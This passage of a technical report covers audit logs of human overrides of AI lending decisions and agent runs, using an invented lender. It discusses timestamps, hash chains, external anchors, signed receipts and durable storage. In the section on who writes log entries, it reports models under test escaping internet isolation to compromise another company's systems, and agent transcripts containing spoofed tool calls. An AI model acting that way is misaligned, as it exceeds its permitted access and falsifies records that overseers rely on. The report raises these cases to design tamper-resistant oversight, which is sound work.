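That seems too much for an €8,000 loan. Free text is slow to write and hard to count, and reviewers may include things that do not belong in a log, such as an applicant's illness. Solozobov's format accepts either codes or text. Using both is probably best, with the text limited to one sentence that names a document and a fact. An auditor can check whether the February payslip shows a second salary. It is harder to tell whether that was R-14's real reason because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

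It is less clear whether reviewers should also give reasons when they agree. Solozobov requires a reason for an override but not for an acceptance. Under that rule, at Tarn Credit, where the system often recommends refusing a loan, R-14 could accept a refusal with a click but would have to write a sentence to override it. That may discourage overrides, though how strongly would need to be tested. The sample record for a promotion system in AESIA's *Records guide* avoids this imbalance by including a justification for the decision whether or not the assessor followed the system.

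The objection to asking for a written reason every time is that people will paste the same words. If a sentence takes 30 seconds to write, the 57 overrides would take Tarn Credit's reviewers about half an hour a month and the 1,083 acceptances about nine hours. A reasonable compromise is to require a code for every review, plus a sentence for every override and one in ten acceptances. The software should choose those acceptances only after the reviewer has decided, so that reviewers cannot pay closer attention only to the cases they will have to explain.

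### Full content or fingerprints

The entry for case 4471 mentions a payslip, which shows the applicant's salary, employer and address. If Tarn Credit copied the payslip into the log, everyone with access to the log could see them. Most designs therefore store a reference to the document. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever they can. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging fingerprints and redacted summaries that point to fuller records with stricter access. Solozobov recommends a fingerprint for any input that contains personal data.

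With a reference and a fingerprint, an auditor can check that the payslip in the file today is the one R-14 opened in March, but can't recover the payslip's contents from the fingerprint. If Tarn Credit deleted the payslip after six months and kept the log for five years, the auditor could prove that a document had existed but not find out what was on it. The company therefore has to keep the original for as long as it wants the fingerprint to be useful.

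Fingerprints also protect short values poorly. Someone who wanted to know an applicant's monthly income could compute the fingerprint of every plausible amount and look for a match, unless the software had mixed a secret value into the original fingerprint. Removing personal data can also cause a mismatch between an entry and its fingerprint. *Traccia* (2026), a platform for monitoring AI systems, adds fingerprints of the input and output and strips sensitive information before storage. If software computes the fingerprint before stripping the information, the stored text will no longer match, and an auditor could not tell this from tampering without seeing the original.

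Each entry in Tarn Credit's log should include the decisions, the reason and the list of items on the screen in full, because they are short and an auditor needs to read them. The payslips and application form can stay in the loan file, with a reference and a fingerprint in the log.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

Tarn Credit's scoring system produces one output for each case, but an AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps, and a person can intervene at any of them. Suppose Tarn Credit adds an agent that completes loan files by emailing applicants for missing documents, checking a credit register and updating the application. "Override" would then be too vague for a log, because a person could intervene in at least five ways.

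The person might approve a plan before the agent starts. *AgentClick* (2026), a tool for reviewing agents' work, includes a demonstration in which the user refines a long plan before the agent carries it out. The entry for such an approval must contain the version of the plan that the person approved and any limits on its scope and duration. Without these, an auditor who finds that the agent emailed an applicant's employer cannot tell whether anyone had agreed to that. Ojewale and colleagues log approvals of models and deployments with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions, and the same fields would suit a plan.

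When a person approves or rejects a single action, such as one email, the entry needs the recipient and the text, since agreeing that the agent may write to an applicant is different from agreeing to a particular message. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an override mechanism even when the person approves the action. By that definition, a reviewer who approved everything would have an override rate of 100%, so an auditor has to check how each company defines an override before comparing their rates.

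When a reviewer edits the agent's work and lets it continue, the log needs both the original and the edited version. Otherwise, an auditor would attribute the reviewer's words to the agent.

Interruptions are harder to record well. According to *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people who see an agent going off course typically have to abort the run and start again. The paper proposes a tool for intervening at the step where the problem arose. If Tarn Credit logged the restart as a new run, an auditor would find one abandoned run and one successful run, with nothing to connect them or show that a person had stepped in. The entry for the second run should refer to the first. The entry for the interruption should list the steps the agent had already finished, because any emails it had sent would still be in applicants' inboxes.

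A rollback undoes steps that have taken effect, so it corresponds to reversing a loan decision. Its log entry must separate the steps the person undid, such as changes to an application that Tarn Credit reversed by restoring an old version, from those nobody could undo, such as sending an email.

The override rate is also harder to define for an agent. If a person edits one email in a run of 40 steps, the rate is one in 40 by steps but one in one by runs, and a log should allow both calculations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every step to a reviewer, which would make the counting easy, satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose.

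When several agents share the work, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns, no single log captures the complete decision. The entries need a common run identifier so that an auditor can link them. They also need to name the person each agent acted for because, as *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes, a trace can list every call without showing which actions belong to a particular delegation of authority. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, would add each transfer of authority and the owner of the final decision. It argues that logs without this information fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. The article's wording hardly supports so strict a reading, but the owner field would be useful if an agent drafted a decision, R-14 edited it and a supervisor signed it.

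### Who writes the entry

The software around the agent should write these entries, not the agent itself. An agent cannot reliably record its own interruption, because the person may shut it down before it can write anything. The agent's account may also be false. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A security test is very different from a lending decision, but this one shows that an agent's transcript can contain things that did not happen.

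In the design by Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog, the trusted component is a collector, a program that records the agent's prompts, actions and replies. The agent has no tool that can reach the stored log or the key that signs it. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, specialist agents likewise never control storage or auditing, and the central software also tracks pending approvals and cancellations. Both papers describe designs without reporting results from running them.

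Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version of such a log. They attach pieces of code they call emitters to the software that trains and runs a model. One emitter sits between users and the model and logs a fingerprint of each request and response. People enter approvals through a separate tool that prompts them for an owner, a reason and the scope. Ojewale and colleagues built this version to show that the log needs few changes to existing software. They did not study how auditors would use it, which they leave to future work.

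The same division suits Tarn Credit's human reviewers. The loan software should fill in the times, the version, the authority and the documents opened, and R-14 should supply only the decision and the reason.

An entry can come from the right author and still omit information an auditor needs. Kainan and Hershman's format has an optional reviewer field, which holds a login or email address but no time or decision. Their example names the same developer as the owner of the work and its reviewer. A valid signature on that record would show that nobody had changed it since signing, but not what the developer checked. A collector also records only what passes through it. If Tarn Credit's agent could reach the email server by another route, the collector would record neither the messages sent that way nor a reviewer's attempt to stop them.

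## Recording when the intervention happened

The event time in the entry for case 4471 is 10:15:45. This means only that some clock showed 10:15:45 when some software read it. The clock could have been wrong, and the software could have read it when R-14 clicked "approve", when the click reached the server, or when the database saved the decision. These moments are usually a fraction of a second apart, but if R-14's connection dropped after the click, the gap could be ten minutes. An auditor therefore has to find out which clock the software read for each recorded time, and at which step it did so.

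### Five times for one intervention

One override can have five recorded times, often from several clocks. The clocks and the time of the letter in the table are new and invented.

| Time | Case 4471, 3 March 2026 | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Output made | 09:40:00 | Scoring software |
| Case shown | 10:12:05 | R-14's browser |
| Decision entered (event time) | 10:15:45 | Loan server |
| Entry written (recording time) | 10:15:47 | Log database |
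| Outcome carried out | 10:31:20, loan offer sent | Mail system |

Tarn Credit's log entry contains the middle three of the five times. An auditor has to get the other two from the records of the scoring software and the mail system.

An auditor mostly needs to compare these times in pairs. The review time runs from the case appearing to the decision, and a very short one may indicate inattention. Whether the decision came before or after the outcome distinguishes an override from a reversal. A long gap between the decision and the log entry suggests that someone wrote the entry from memory. For small approvals, a reviewer could use only the part of the intervention window between the case appearing and the loan being issued.

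Each of these pairs combines two clocks, so an error in either one changes the result.

### How the times go wrong

Process mining studies work processes through the logs that software keeps of them. Its researchers rely on timestamps to put events in order, so they have had to learn how timestamps fail. According to *Object-centric event-data imperfection patterns* (Sadeghianasl, Wynn and colleagues, 2026), much of their work on faulty logs still builds on an older list of eleven common faults. Three of these concern timestamps, and *Enhancing Event Log Quality* (Fischer, Goel and colleagues) presents automatic checks for them and for other timestamp faults.

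The simplest problem is that clocks differ. An uncorrected computer clock can easily drift by a second or more a day, so after a month two servers may be half a minute apart. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) points out that when a log combines data from several systems, unsynchronised clocks make its timestamps only partly comparable.

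A laptop's clock is less reliable than a server's because the user may be able to set it. Suppose a reviewer looks at a case for ten seconds. The browser records when the case appeared, and the server records when the reviewer decided. If the laptop is five minutes fast, the recorded review time is minus 4 minutes and 50 seconds. If it is five minutes slow, the recorded time is 5 minutes and 10 seconds. An auditor would notice the negative figure but probably not the error in the positive one, which makes a hasty review look careful.

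Negative durations turn up in real logs. *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining* (Ardimento, 2026) checked hospital records for them and for patients whose discharge came before their admission. It replaced the recorded hour with the nearest clinically reliable time for the same patient, but only where this made the sequence plausible. That is reasonable for studying how patients move through a hospital, but an override log should keep the original time beside the corrected one, because an auditor who finds only the corrected time can't tell a repair from tampering.

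Time zones produce errors of whole hours. On 25 October 2026, clocks in much of the EU went back from 03:00 to 02:00, so that hour happened twice. If Tarn Credit logged local time, a small approval that the system made at 02:50 and issued half an hour later could have an issue time of 02:20. The usual solution is to record everything in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time, and convert it only for display. EU trading venues use UTC when they send data to consolidated tapes, which are combined market feeds. *Consolidated Tape Provider (CTP)* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, confirms that these timestamps need at least six decimal places of a second and a standard format, which ends in "Z" for UTC.

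Dates can also be ambiguous, since 05/03 can mean 5 March or 3 May. Software that assumes the wrong order will move that override by two months. The error can't affect an override on 13 March, because there is no thirteenth month. If an auditor finds wrong dates only for overrides made in the first twelve days of a month, the software has probably swapped the day and the month.

Rounding loses information even when every clock is right. If Tarn Credit cut its times to the minute, the review of case 4471 would run from 10:12 to 10:15 and could have lasted anywhere between two and four minutes. The log would also not show the order of events within the same minute. In three real logs, Van der Aa and colleagues found that at least two events shared a timestamp in 6.1% of traffic fine cases, 38.3% of loan application cases and 93.4% of IT incident cases. When they cut the times in simulated logs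 to the minute, about half of the cases became ambiguous.

They then used the rest of each log to estimate how likely each possible order was. In the simulations, they measured how closely cases followed the prescribed process, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version of their method was off by 0.003 on average, compared with 0.023 when they dropped the ambiguous cases. An auditor could use such a method to estimate how often Tarn Credit followed its procedure. It is much less useful for a single disputed case, because it assumes the case probably went the way the others did, and the auditor is trying to find out whether it did.

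Mixing precise and coarse timestamps can reverse the recorded order of events. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a hospital that records an admission at 10:23:12 but the doctor's examination only to the hour, as 10:00:00, so the examination appears to come first. If Tarn Credit's mail system recorded only the date of each letter, and the export filled in midnight as the time, every letter would appear to have been sent before that day's overrides.

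One click can also give many events the same timestamp. In another of their examples, a doctor submits a form at the end of an examination, and the log records the blood pressure reading, the temperature reading and the airway check at the same time. The same would happen at Tarn Credit if a reviewer worked through twelve cases and then pressed "save all". The twelve event times would be identical, and most of the review times would be too long. Software may also hold finished entries in memory and write them together every few minutes, but that does little harm as long as each entry keeps its own event time.

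People sometimes type entries in later. Hospital staff, for example, may record their work only at the end of a shift, as van der Aa and colleagues note. Suppose a supervisor at Tarn Credit stops a payment by phone at 16:20 and types the entry at 09:05 the next morning. If the log kept only the recording time, the supervisor would seem to have acted after the payment was due to go out, while keeping only the typed event time would hide the delay of almost 17 hours. The log needs both times and a field showing whether the event time came from software or from a person. The user must not be able to edit the recording time.

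Typed times also contain errors. The 2019 paper *Multiperspective Conformance Analysis of Central Venous Catheter Installation Procedure* examines a log that people compiled by watching videos of 20 procedures. It gives an example where one step ends at 19:39 on 15 January and the next begins at 19:39 on 16 January. In another case, the times jump from 20:46 to 21:47 within a few steps. A gap of exactly a day, or of about an hour in a job that takes minutes, is more likely to be a typing error than a long pause.

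Missing times can be hard to recognise because many systems turn an empty time into a date in 1970. Fischer and colleagues therefore treat any time before 1971 as missing. If the software read an empty "case appeared" field as 1 January 1970 in just one of Tarn Credit's 1,140 review records for March, the average review time would rise by about 18 days. Fischer and colleagues also look for times in the future and for people who seem to be doing two things at once. If R-14 had two cases open for the same four minutes, either a time is wrong or R-14 was dividing attention between them, and the auditor can't credit four minutes to each.

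Each kind of fault gets a score from 0 to 1. For precision, the score is (1 − m/6)², where m is the average number of time units missing from the end of each timestamp, counting down to milliseconds. A log kept to the second lacks one unit and scores 0.69, and one kept to the minute lacks two and scores 0.44. The precision score measures only how finely times are recorded, so a log with milliseconds from a clock that is an hour wrong would still score 1.

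### Keeping clocks together

A computer synchronises its clock by requesting the correct time from a time server and allowing for the delay in getting a reply. Suppose Tarn Credit's mail server sends a request when its own clock shows 14:00:00.000. The time server replies immediately, at 14:00:00.530 by its clock, and the reply arrives when the mail server's clock shows 14:00:00.060. The round trip took 60 milliseconds. If each direction took half of that, the correct time on arrival was 14:00:00.560, so the mail server's clock is 500 milliseconds slow. If the two directions took different times, this estimate is wrong by at most 30 milliseconds.

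A computer's clock drifts, so synchronisation software corrects it regularly. The software usually corrects small errors by running the clock slightly faster or slower for a while. If it instead sets a fast clock back by three seconds, an entry written after the correction can have an earlier time than one written before it. The software can log the errors it measures and the corrections it makes. An auditor should ask for that log, because without it they can't check a company's claim such as "our clocks are within 1.5 seconds".

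Financial markets have some of the strictest clock rules, because regulators who suspect market abuse need to put orders from several trading venues into one sequence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574*, usually called RTS 25, set the limits under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Clocks could differ from UTC by at most 100 microseconds for high-frequency algorithmic trading and one millisecond for most other electronic trading. The limit was one second for voice trading, negotiated deals, and systems where a person has to respond to a request for a price.

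The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) replaced RTS 25 on 2 March 2026, according to a law firm's note, A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The new regulation keeps the same three tolerances but requires finer timestamps for the fastest systems, to 0.1 microseconds instead of 1.

The one-second tolerance for trading by people is the closest match for override logs, and UN Regulation 157 has the same limit for a driver taking over from a car. The European Commission gives two reasons for the trading tolerance in the recitals. When people do the trading, several events are less likely to fall within the same second. There is also a delay between agreeing a trade and entering it in the system, so a more accurate clock wouldn't necessarily produce a more accurate record. The second reason applies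 equally to override logs when a supervisor enters an override the next morning.

Tarn Credit's lending falls outside these rules, but the company could usefully copy one of them. Trading firms must be able to identify the exact point at which their systems apply a timestamp and show that this point stays the same. They must also review their clock arrangements at least once a year. If a software update at Tarn Credit moved the event time from the click to the saving of the decision, every review would appear to take slightly longer. An auditor comparing February with April might conclude that reviewers had become more careful.

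### Two events, two seconds apart

Suppose a fault at Tarn Credit releases a refusal letter that should have waited for a reviewer's signature. The browser shows the case at 14:02:10, the server records an override at 14:02:14, and the mail system sends the letter at 14:02:16. The letter contradicted an existing decision if the override came first; otherwise, the override reversed a refusal that had already been sent.

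Suppose the log shows that a case appeared at 14:02:10 and the reviewer decided at 14:02:14, and that each clock is within 1.5 seconds of true time, including any rounding. The case then appeared between 14:02:08.5 and 14:02:11.5, and the reviewer decided between 14:02:12.5 and 14:02:15.5. The review took at least 1 second (from 11.5 to 12.5) and at most 7 seconds (from 8.5 to 15.5). In general, the true interval can differ from the recorded one by up to the sum of the two maximum clock errors, here 3 seconds.

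The same calculation for the override and the letter gives 2 ± 3 seconds. The letter may have gone out anywhere from one second before the override to five seconds after it, so the auditor can't establish the order from these times. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) has the same rule for ordinary signed timestamps, whose order is certain only if they differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Even the one-second tolerance from the trading rules would just fail this test, because the two tolerances would add up to two seconds, which is exactly the difference between the recorded times. A tolerance of one millisecond would pass easily, provided the log also recorded milliseconds.

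The override probably came first. If the two errors are independent and equally likely to take any value within the limits, the chance that the letter went out earlier is 1 in 18. But a slow clock tends to stay slow until someone corrects it, so the same error may affect every case that day, and looking at more of those cases would not average it out.

Sequence numbers would establish the order of events without better clocks. One database could number the override 901 and the letter 902. The mail system would have to obtain its number before sending the letter, because a number obtained afterwards would show only when it reported the letter. Ideally, the mail system would also record which decision it had read before sending. The review time would still be uncertain, because sequence numbers don't show how long anything took.

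Using a single clock can settle both the order of events and the length of the review. If the loan server stamps all three events as they happen, its error is the same for each and cancels out when the times are compared. The letter is later than the override even if the clock is an hour wrong, provided nobody set it back in between. The only remaining error is rounding. If the server cuts its times to whole seconds, the review took between three and five seconds.

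The server, though, only records when it sent the page and when the click arrived, so its figure includes the time the page took to travel and load. Tarn Credit could instead have the browser time the review with an internal counter, which works like a stopwatch and is unaffected by changes to the laptop's clock. The browser would send the duration with the decision.

For most overrides, these clock errors don't matter much. With the same errors, the review of case 4471 could have taken anywhere from 3 minutes 37 seconds to 3 minutes 43 seconds, and no auditor would reach a different conclusion because of that difference. Tarn Credit needs precision mainly for very short reviews and for overrides close to when a decision takes effect.

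### Signed times from an outside authority

All the clocks in these examples belong to Tarn Credit or its staff. Someone at the company could set one back and write an entry for an override that never happened. A trusted timestamp guards against this backdating because the time comes from an outside body, called a time-stamping authority. Adams and colleagues define the procedure in RFC 3161, an internet specification.

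Tarn Credit's software computes a fingerprint of the finished entry and sends only the fingerprint to the authority. The authority adds the time from a trustworthy source and a unique serial number, signs the result with a key it uses only for this purpose, and returns it as a token. Tarn Credit checks that the token contains the right fingerprint and stores it with the entry. An auditor can later recompute the fingerprint, compare it with the one in the token, and verify the authority's signature.

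The authority sees only the entry's fingerprint. The specification forbids the authority from examining the fingerprint beyond checking its length, or naming the requester in the token. This protects the applicant's privacy, but it also means the authority cannot vouch for the entry's contents.

Suppose the token for case 4471 has the time 10:15:49. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, so under that policy the entry existed by 10:15:50. The token does not prove that R-14 clicked "approve" at 10:15:45, that the person using the account was R-14, or that the payslip showed a second salary. The token would be just as valid if a manager had invented the whole override that morning.

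A token is much better evidence that an entry was not invented later. If the applicant had complained in September and Tarn Credit had then created an entry with an event time of 3 March, an honest authority would have dated the token September. The auditor would see a six-month gap between the event time and the first proof that the entry existed. This works only if the company normally requests tokens promptly. If it requested them once a month, an entry could be created almost a month late without looking unusual. Adams and colleagues suggest getting the token for a digital signature within minutes or hours, which seems a sensible target for overrides too. Tarn Credit could request a token for each entry or for a whole batch. A batch token would also serve as an external anchor for the log.

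The authority's signing key has a limited life, so if Tarn Credit keeps its log for years, it should have old tokens stamped again before they become unreliable. If someone steals the key, they can produce backdated tokens, and an auditor can no longer trust any token signed with it without other evidence. The authority's record of the tokens it issued may help separate genuine tokens from false ones. Tarn Credit could also get a second token from a different authority at the start, so that a thief would need both keys.

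## Keeping entries from being lost, changed or removed

An outside timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but someone can still delete the entry and its timestamp token together. At Tarn Credit, at least four kinds of people might try to do this.

R-14 might want to change the reason logged for a loan that went bad, but can reach the log only through the loan software. A database administrator can edit or delete entries directly. The vendor can do whatever its support accounts allow, and it also writes the software that creates the entries. An intruder starts with no access and usually tries to gain an administrator's, often to erase traces of the break-in. Any insider may be acting on a manager's orders, so the auditor has to consider that Tarn Credit itself may want an entry removed.

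### Access limits and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to let the loan software add entries and prevent reviewers' accounts from changing them. AESIA's records guide also recommends recording who opened the records, when, from where and with what permission. It suggests keeping a second copy for people who only need to read the records. In its example, the person who captures the records is independent of those who develop or administer the system.

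These limits work well against R-14 but poorly against the administrators who set them, because an administrator can grant themselves the right to delete entries, use it, and then revoke it. The auditor would find out only from a record of administrators' actions that the administrators could not edit.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or erasing the entries already on it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) notes that cryptography cannot do this, and gives a writable CD-ROM and a paper printout as examples of media that can. Today a company would more likely rent cloud storage with a lock on deletion, and the auditor should check who can shorten or lift the lock. Even a perfect lock protects only entries that reach the storage, and it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Someone could also destroy the whole device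 or present a different one.

The other protections are tamper-evident. They leave the administrator able to delete an entry, but give the auditor a way to detect it.

### A short hash chain

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. A real fingerprint covers the whole entry and is long enough to make it impractical to construct a different entry with the same fingerprint. This example uses a simplified two-digit fingerprint that a reader can check by hand. The software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the last two digits of the case number, and keeps the last two digits of the result. For case 4471, the previous fingerprint is 52, so the calculation is 3 × 52 + 71 = 227 and the new fingerprint is 27.

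| Case | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the deletion | Fingerprint after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4468 | 20,318 | 52 | 20,318 | 52 |
| 4471 (override) | 20,319 | 27 | Deleted | None |
| 4475 | 20,320 | 56 | 20,319 | 31 |
| 4480 | 20,321 | 48 | 20,320 | 73 |

Suppose the borrower in case 4471 stops paying in May, and a manager asks an administrator to remove the evidence that a reviewer overrode a refusal. If the administrator deletes the entry and does nothing else, the auditor will notice. Case 4475 now follows case 4468, so its fingerprint should be 31, the last two digits of 3 × 52 + 75 = 231, but the log still has 56.

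A more careful administrator renumbers the later entries and recomputes all their fingerprints, as in the last two columns. Every link is then correct and the numbers have no gap. The calculation requires no secret, and an ordinary laptop could redo several months of Tarn Credit's entries in about a second.

A hash chain on its own exposes accidental damage, clumsy edits, and changes by someone who can alter one entry but not the entries after it. It does not protect against an administrator who can rewrite the whole log.

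### Anchors outside the company

The auditor needs a fingerprint that the administrator cannot change to catch the careful administrator. Suppose case 4480 was the last entry on 3 March, and at midnight the software sent the entry's number, 20,321, and its fingerprint, 48, to the audit firm. After the administrator deletes that entry in May, number 20,321 belongs to an entry from 4 March with a different fingerprint. The fingerprint sent for 2 March still matches the log but none of the later ones do, so the auditor also knows that the first altered entry dates from 3 March.

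The anchors don't show what the missing entry contained, so the auditor needs an old backup or the loan file to find out. The auditor also has to get the anchors from whoever received them, because an administrator asked to supply them could create new ones that match the altered log.

Midnight anchors do not protect an entry until the midnight after it is made. If the administrator had deleted the entry for case 4471 at 15:00 on 3 March, less than five hours after R-14 made it, the software would have computed that night's anchor from a log without the override. The chain, the numbers and every anchor would still be consistent, and nothing in the log would show that the entry had existed.

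Hourly anchors would cut the longest unprotected period from a day to an hour. Tarn Credit could also anchor each entry as it is made, for instance with RFC 3161 signed timestamps. At 1,140 reviews a month, that would be only about 50 anchors per working day.

Anchors also expose a rollback, in which someone replaces the log with an older copy. If Tarn Credit's server failed on 5 March and staff restored the backup from 2 March, the log would be missing entries but its chain would still be valid. The anchors for 3 and 4 March would have no matching entries, so the auditor would know that two days were missing, but not whether the server had really failed.

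A fork, where the company keeps two versions of the log, is harder to detect. Tarn Credit could keep one version with the override and one without, and send the first version's anchors to its auditor and the second's to a regulator. Each recipient would find that the log they received matched their anchors. They would discover the fork only by comparing anchors, which is a good reason to publish them in one place.

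Companies can also anchor each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange and record the latest values of their hash chains, so that if someone later rewrites one log, it will no longer match the values recorded in the others. If Tarn Credit did this with its vendor, an administrator acting alone at either firm could not rewrite a log unnoticed. The two firms could still do so together, and they might both want to remove the same entry after a complaint about the scoring software, so an unrelated third party is a better choice.

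### Keys that change after every entry

An administrator can change a log entry and recompute its fingerprint, because anyone can compute a fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a way to prevent this by adding a secret key that changes with every entry.

The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. For entry number j, the logging machine extends the hash chain to get a new fingerprint, Yⱼ. It then combines Yⱼ with the current key, Aⱼ, to produce a short code that nobody can compute without the key. It uses a one-way function H to compute the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and then erases Aⱼ. Working out an earlier key from a later one is impractical. The trusted machine knows A₀, so it can compute every key and check every code.

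Suppose an intruder takes over Tarn Credit's server just after entry 20,321 and finds only the key for entry 20,322. They can write whatever they like from then on and delete older entries. But they can't hide the removal of entry 20,319 as the careful administrator did, because that requires making new codes for the entries after it, and the keys for those entries no longer exist on the server.

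Schneier and Kelsey describe three limits. Entries made after an intruder takes over the logging machine have no protection. The trusted machine detects a deletion only when the logging machine next contacts it, which could be much later. If the intruder arrives after the logging machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key, that entry is exposed too. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey adds that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

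The method protects better against intruders than against insiders. An administrator who set up the server may have kept a copy of A₀, and could then compute every later key and forge the whole log. To prevent this, Tarn Credit would have to let an outside party create A₀ and install it without showing it to the company's administrators. But that party could then forge entries, because it would know A₀. Digital signatures avoid this problem because nobody can create a signature with the key used to check it.

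Schneier and Kelsey designed the method for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They write that where a fast and reliable connection is always available, the machine can encrypt each entry and send it to the trusted machine at once. Tarn Credit's servers are always online, so this is probably its best option. If another organisation receives a full copy of each entry within seconds, the auditor can detect a later deletion and read what the administrator deleted. The drawback is that the other organisation now stores personal data, though in encrypted form.

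### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

To check case 4471 in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every link from that entry to the next anchor. A Merkle tree makes the check quicker. The software computes a fingerprint for each entry in a batch, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until only one, the root, is left. It then anchors the root.

An auditor who has one entry from a batch of eight needs only three other fingerprints to recompute the root: those of the neighbouring entry, the neighbouring pair and the other group of four. In a batch of all 1,140 of Tarn Credit's review records from March, eleven would be enough. An applicant could use the same method to check that the March batch included the record of their own case, without seeing anyone else's.

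A successful check proves only that the entry was in the batch. If the administrator removed an override before the software computed the root, the tree would still be valid.

The number of entries also needs protection. When a tree has an odd number of entries, some software pairs the last one with itself. A batch of three entries then has the same root as a batch of four in which the last entry appears twice, so one override could be counted as two. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by signing the number of entries along with the root.

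The same prototype issues a signed receipt for each record, containing the record's fingerprint and sequence number. Receipts help with the deletion at 15:00, which happened before any anchor existed. If R-14 had kept the receipt for case 4471 somewhere the administrator could not reach, R-14 could demand the matching record, and Tarn Credit would be unable to produce it. This works only if someone keeps the receipts and thinks to use them, which a reviewer who colluded in the deletion would not do. Tarn Credit could also send each applicant a receipt with the decision letter.

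Anyone who checks a receipt must get the checking key from an independent source. Otherwise, an administrator could sign a false receipt with a new key and supply the matching checking key. Beshane's software never accepts a key just because it came with the signature.

### When a crash destroys the evidence

An entry can also be lost without anyone tampering. When a program writes a record, the operating system often keeps it in memory before storing it on disk, and a power failure in that interval destroys it. In case 4471, the log entry came two seconds after R-14's decision. If the server had saved the approval at 10:15:45, confirmed it on R-14's screen, and then failed at 10:15:46, the loan would have gone ahead with no record of the override.

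Beshane shows that a faster logging system cannot remove this problem. If the system acknowledges a decision to whoever asked for it before the disk has finished storing the evidence, a crash in that interval, however short, would destroy the evidence of a decision that someone is already acting on. The system can guarantee that the evidence survives a crash only by making the caller wait for the disk. Background queues and cryptographic proofs don't change this, because they too exist only in memory until something stores them.

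Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks requests to an AI system against a fixed rule and records each result. It replaces an earlier version that logged in the background. Beshane reports that the software released with the earlier version did not reproduce its claimed performance.

The new version lets the operator choose among three modes. Buffered mode passes the record to the operating system and returns a receipt marked "not durable". The other two modes force each record to disk before returning a receipt marked "durable", and differ in how much file information they force to disk with it. Beshane measured all three on an Apple M4 Pro, alongside a version that checked the rule but kept no evidence. These are the results for four parallel workers and 2,048-byte requests.

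| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second | Acknowledges only after storing on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check only | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 | No record kept |
| Buffered | 142 microseconds | 27,193 | No |
| Forced to disk, data | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 | Yes |
| Forced to disk, full | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 | Yes |

Forcing each record to disk limited the prototype to roughly 242 requests a second, about 112 times slower than buffering. Increasing the number of workers from one to eight left throughput unchanged and raised the median delay from 4 to 32 milliseconds, because the prototype stores records strictly one after another to keep their order.

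Tarn Credit should force every review record to disk before confirming the decision. At 242 records a second, it could store all 1,140 of its March reviews in under five seconds and that month's 8,800 small approvals in less than 40 seconds. No reviewer would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds after clicking "approve". The choice would be much harder for a company that screens thousands of AI requests a second.

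The prototype also handles some failures that could confuse an auditor. If it cannot store a record, it stops accepting requests instead of skipping a record number. After a crash, it discards an incomplete final record but does not start if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. If a caller sends the same request twice, perhaps because the connection dropped, the prototype returns the original result and adds nothing to the log. At Tarn Credit, the same rule would prevent a double click from being recorded as two overrides.

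The prototype groups records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before, so that the records can be checked later. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that a given record was in the tree took about 4 microseconds. The cryptography takes very little time compared with disk operations.

Beshane lists several limits. Whoever controls the signing key can fork the history or leave out records that are not yet in a tree, unless the recipients compare their copies or an outside witness keeps copies. If someone restored an older copy of the whole log, it would pass the prototype's checks. The prototype does not verify the times, user names or model names it receives from other software, so a false event time would get a valid signature. A record is "durable" only if the disk has stored what it reports as stored. The measurements come from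 one computer and one simple rule, so another company's disks could give quite different figures.

### When protection itself costs entries

Computing codes and signatures takes processor time, and an overloaded logging system may discard entries. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in logs of system calls, which are the requests programs make to an operating system, such as to open a file. Security teams use these logs to reconstruct what an intruder did.

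Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests 30 times each, including one that simulated a mail server. QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident logger, lost 31% of its log data in the mildest test and 98% in the worst. eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection, lost at most 5%. When Zhao and colleagues added that protection to eAudit, its losses rose to between 10% and 52%. Nitro, which they designed with the protection from the start, never lost more than 2.2%.

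Much of Nitro's advantage comes from giving each processor core its own key, so cores don't have to wait for one another to sign entries. Most of the rest comes from better timing in moving entries from memory towards the disk. On the mail server test under the heaviest load, timing explained 53% of the variation in lost entries and separate keys explained 43%.

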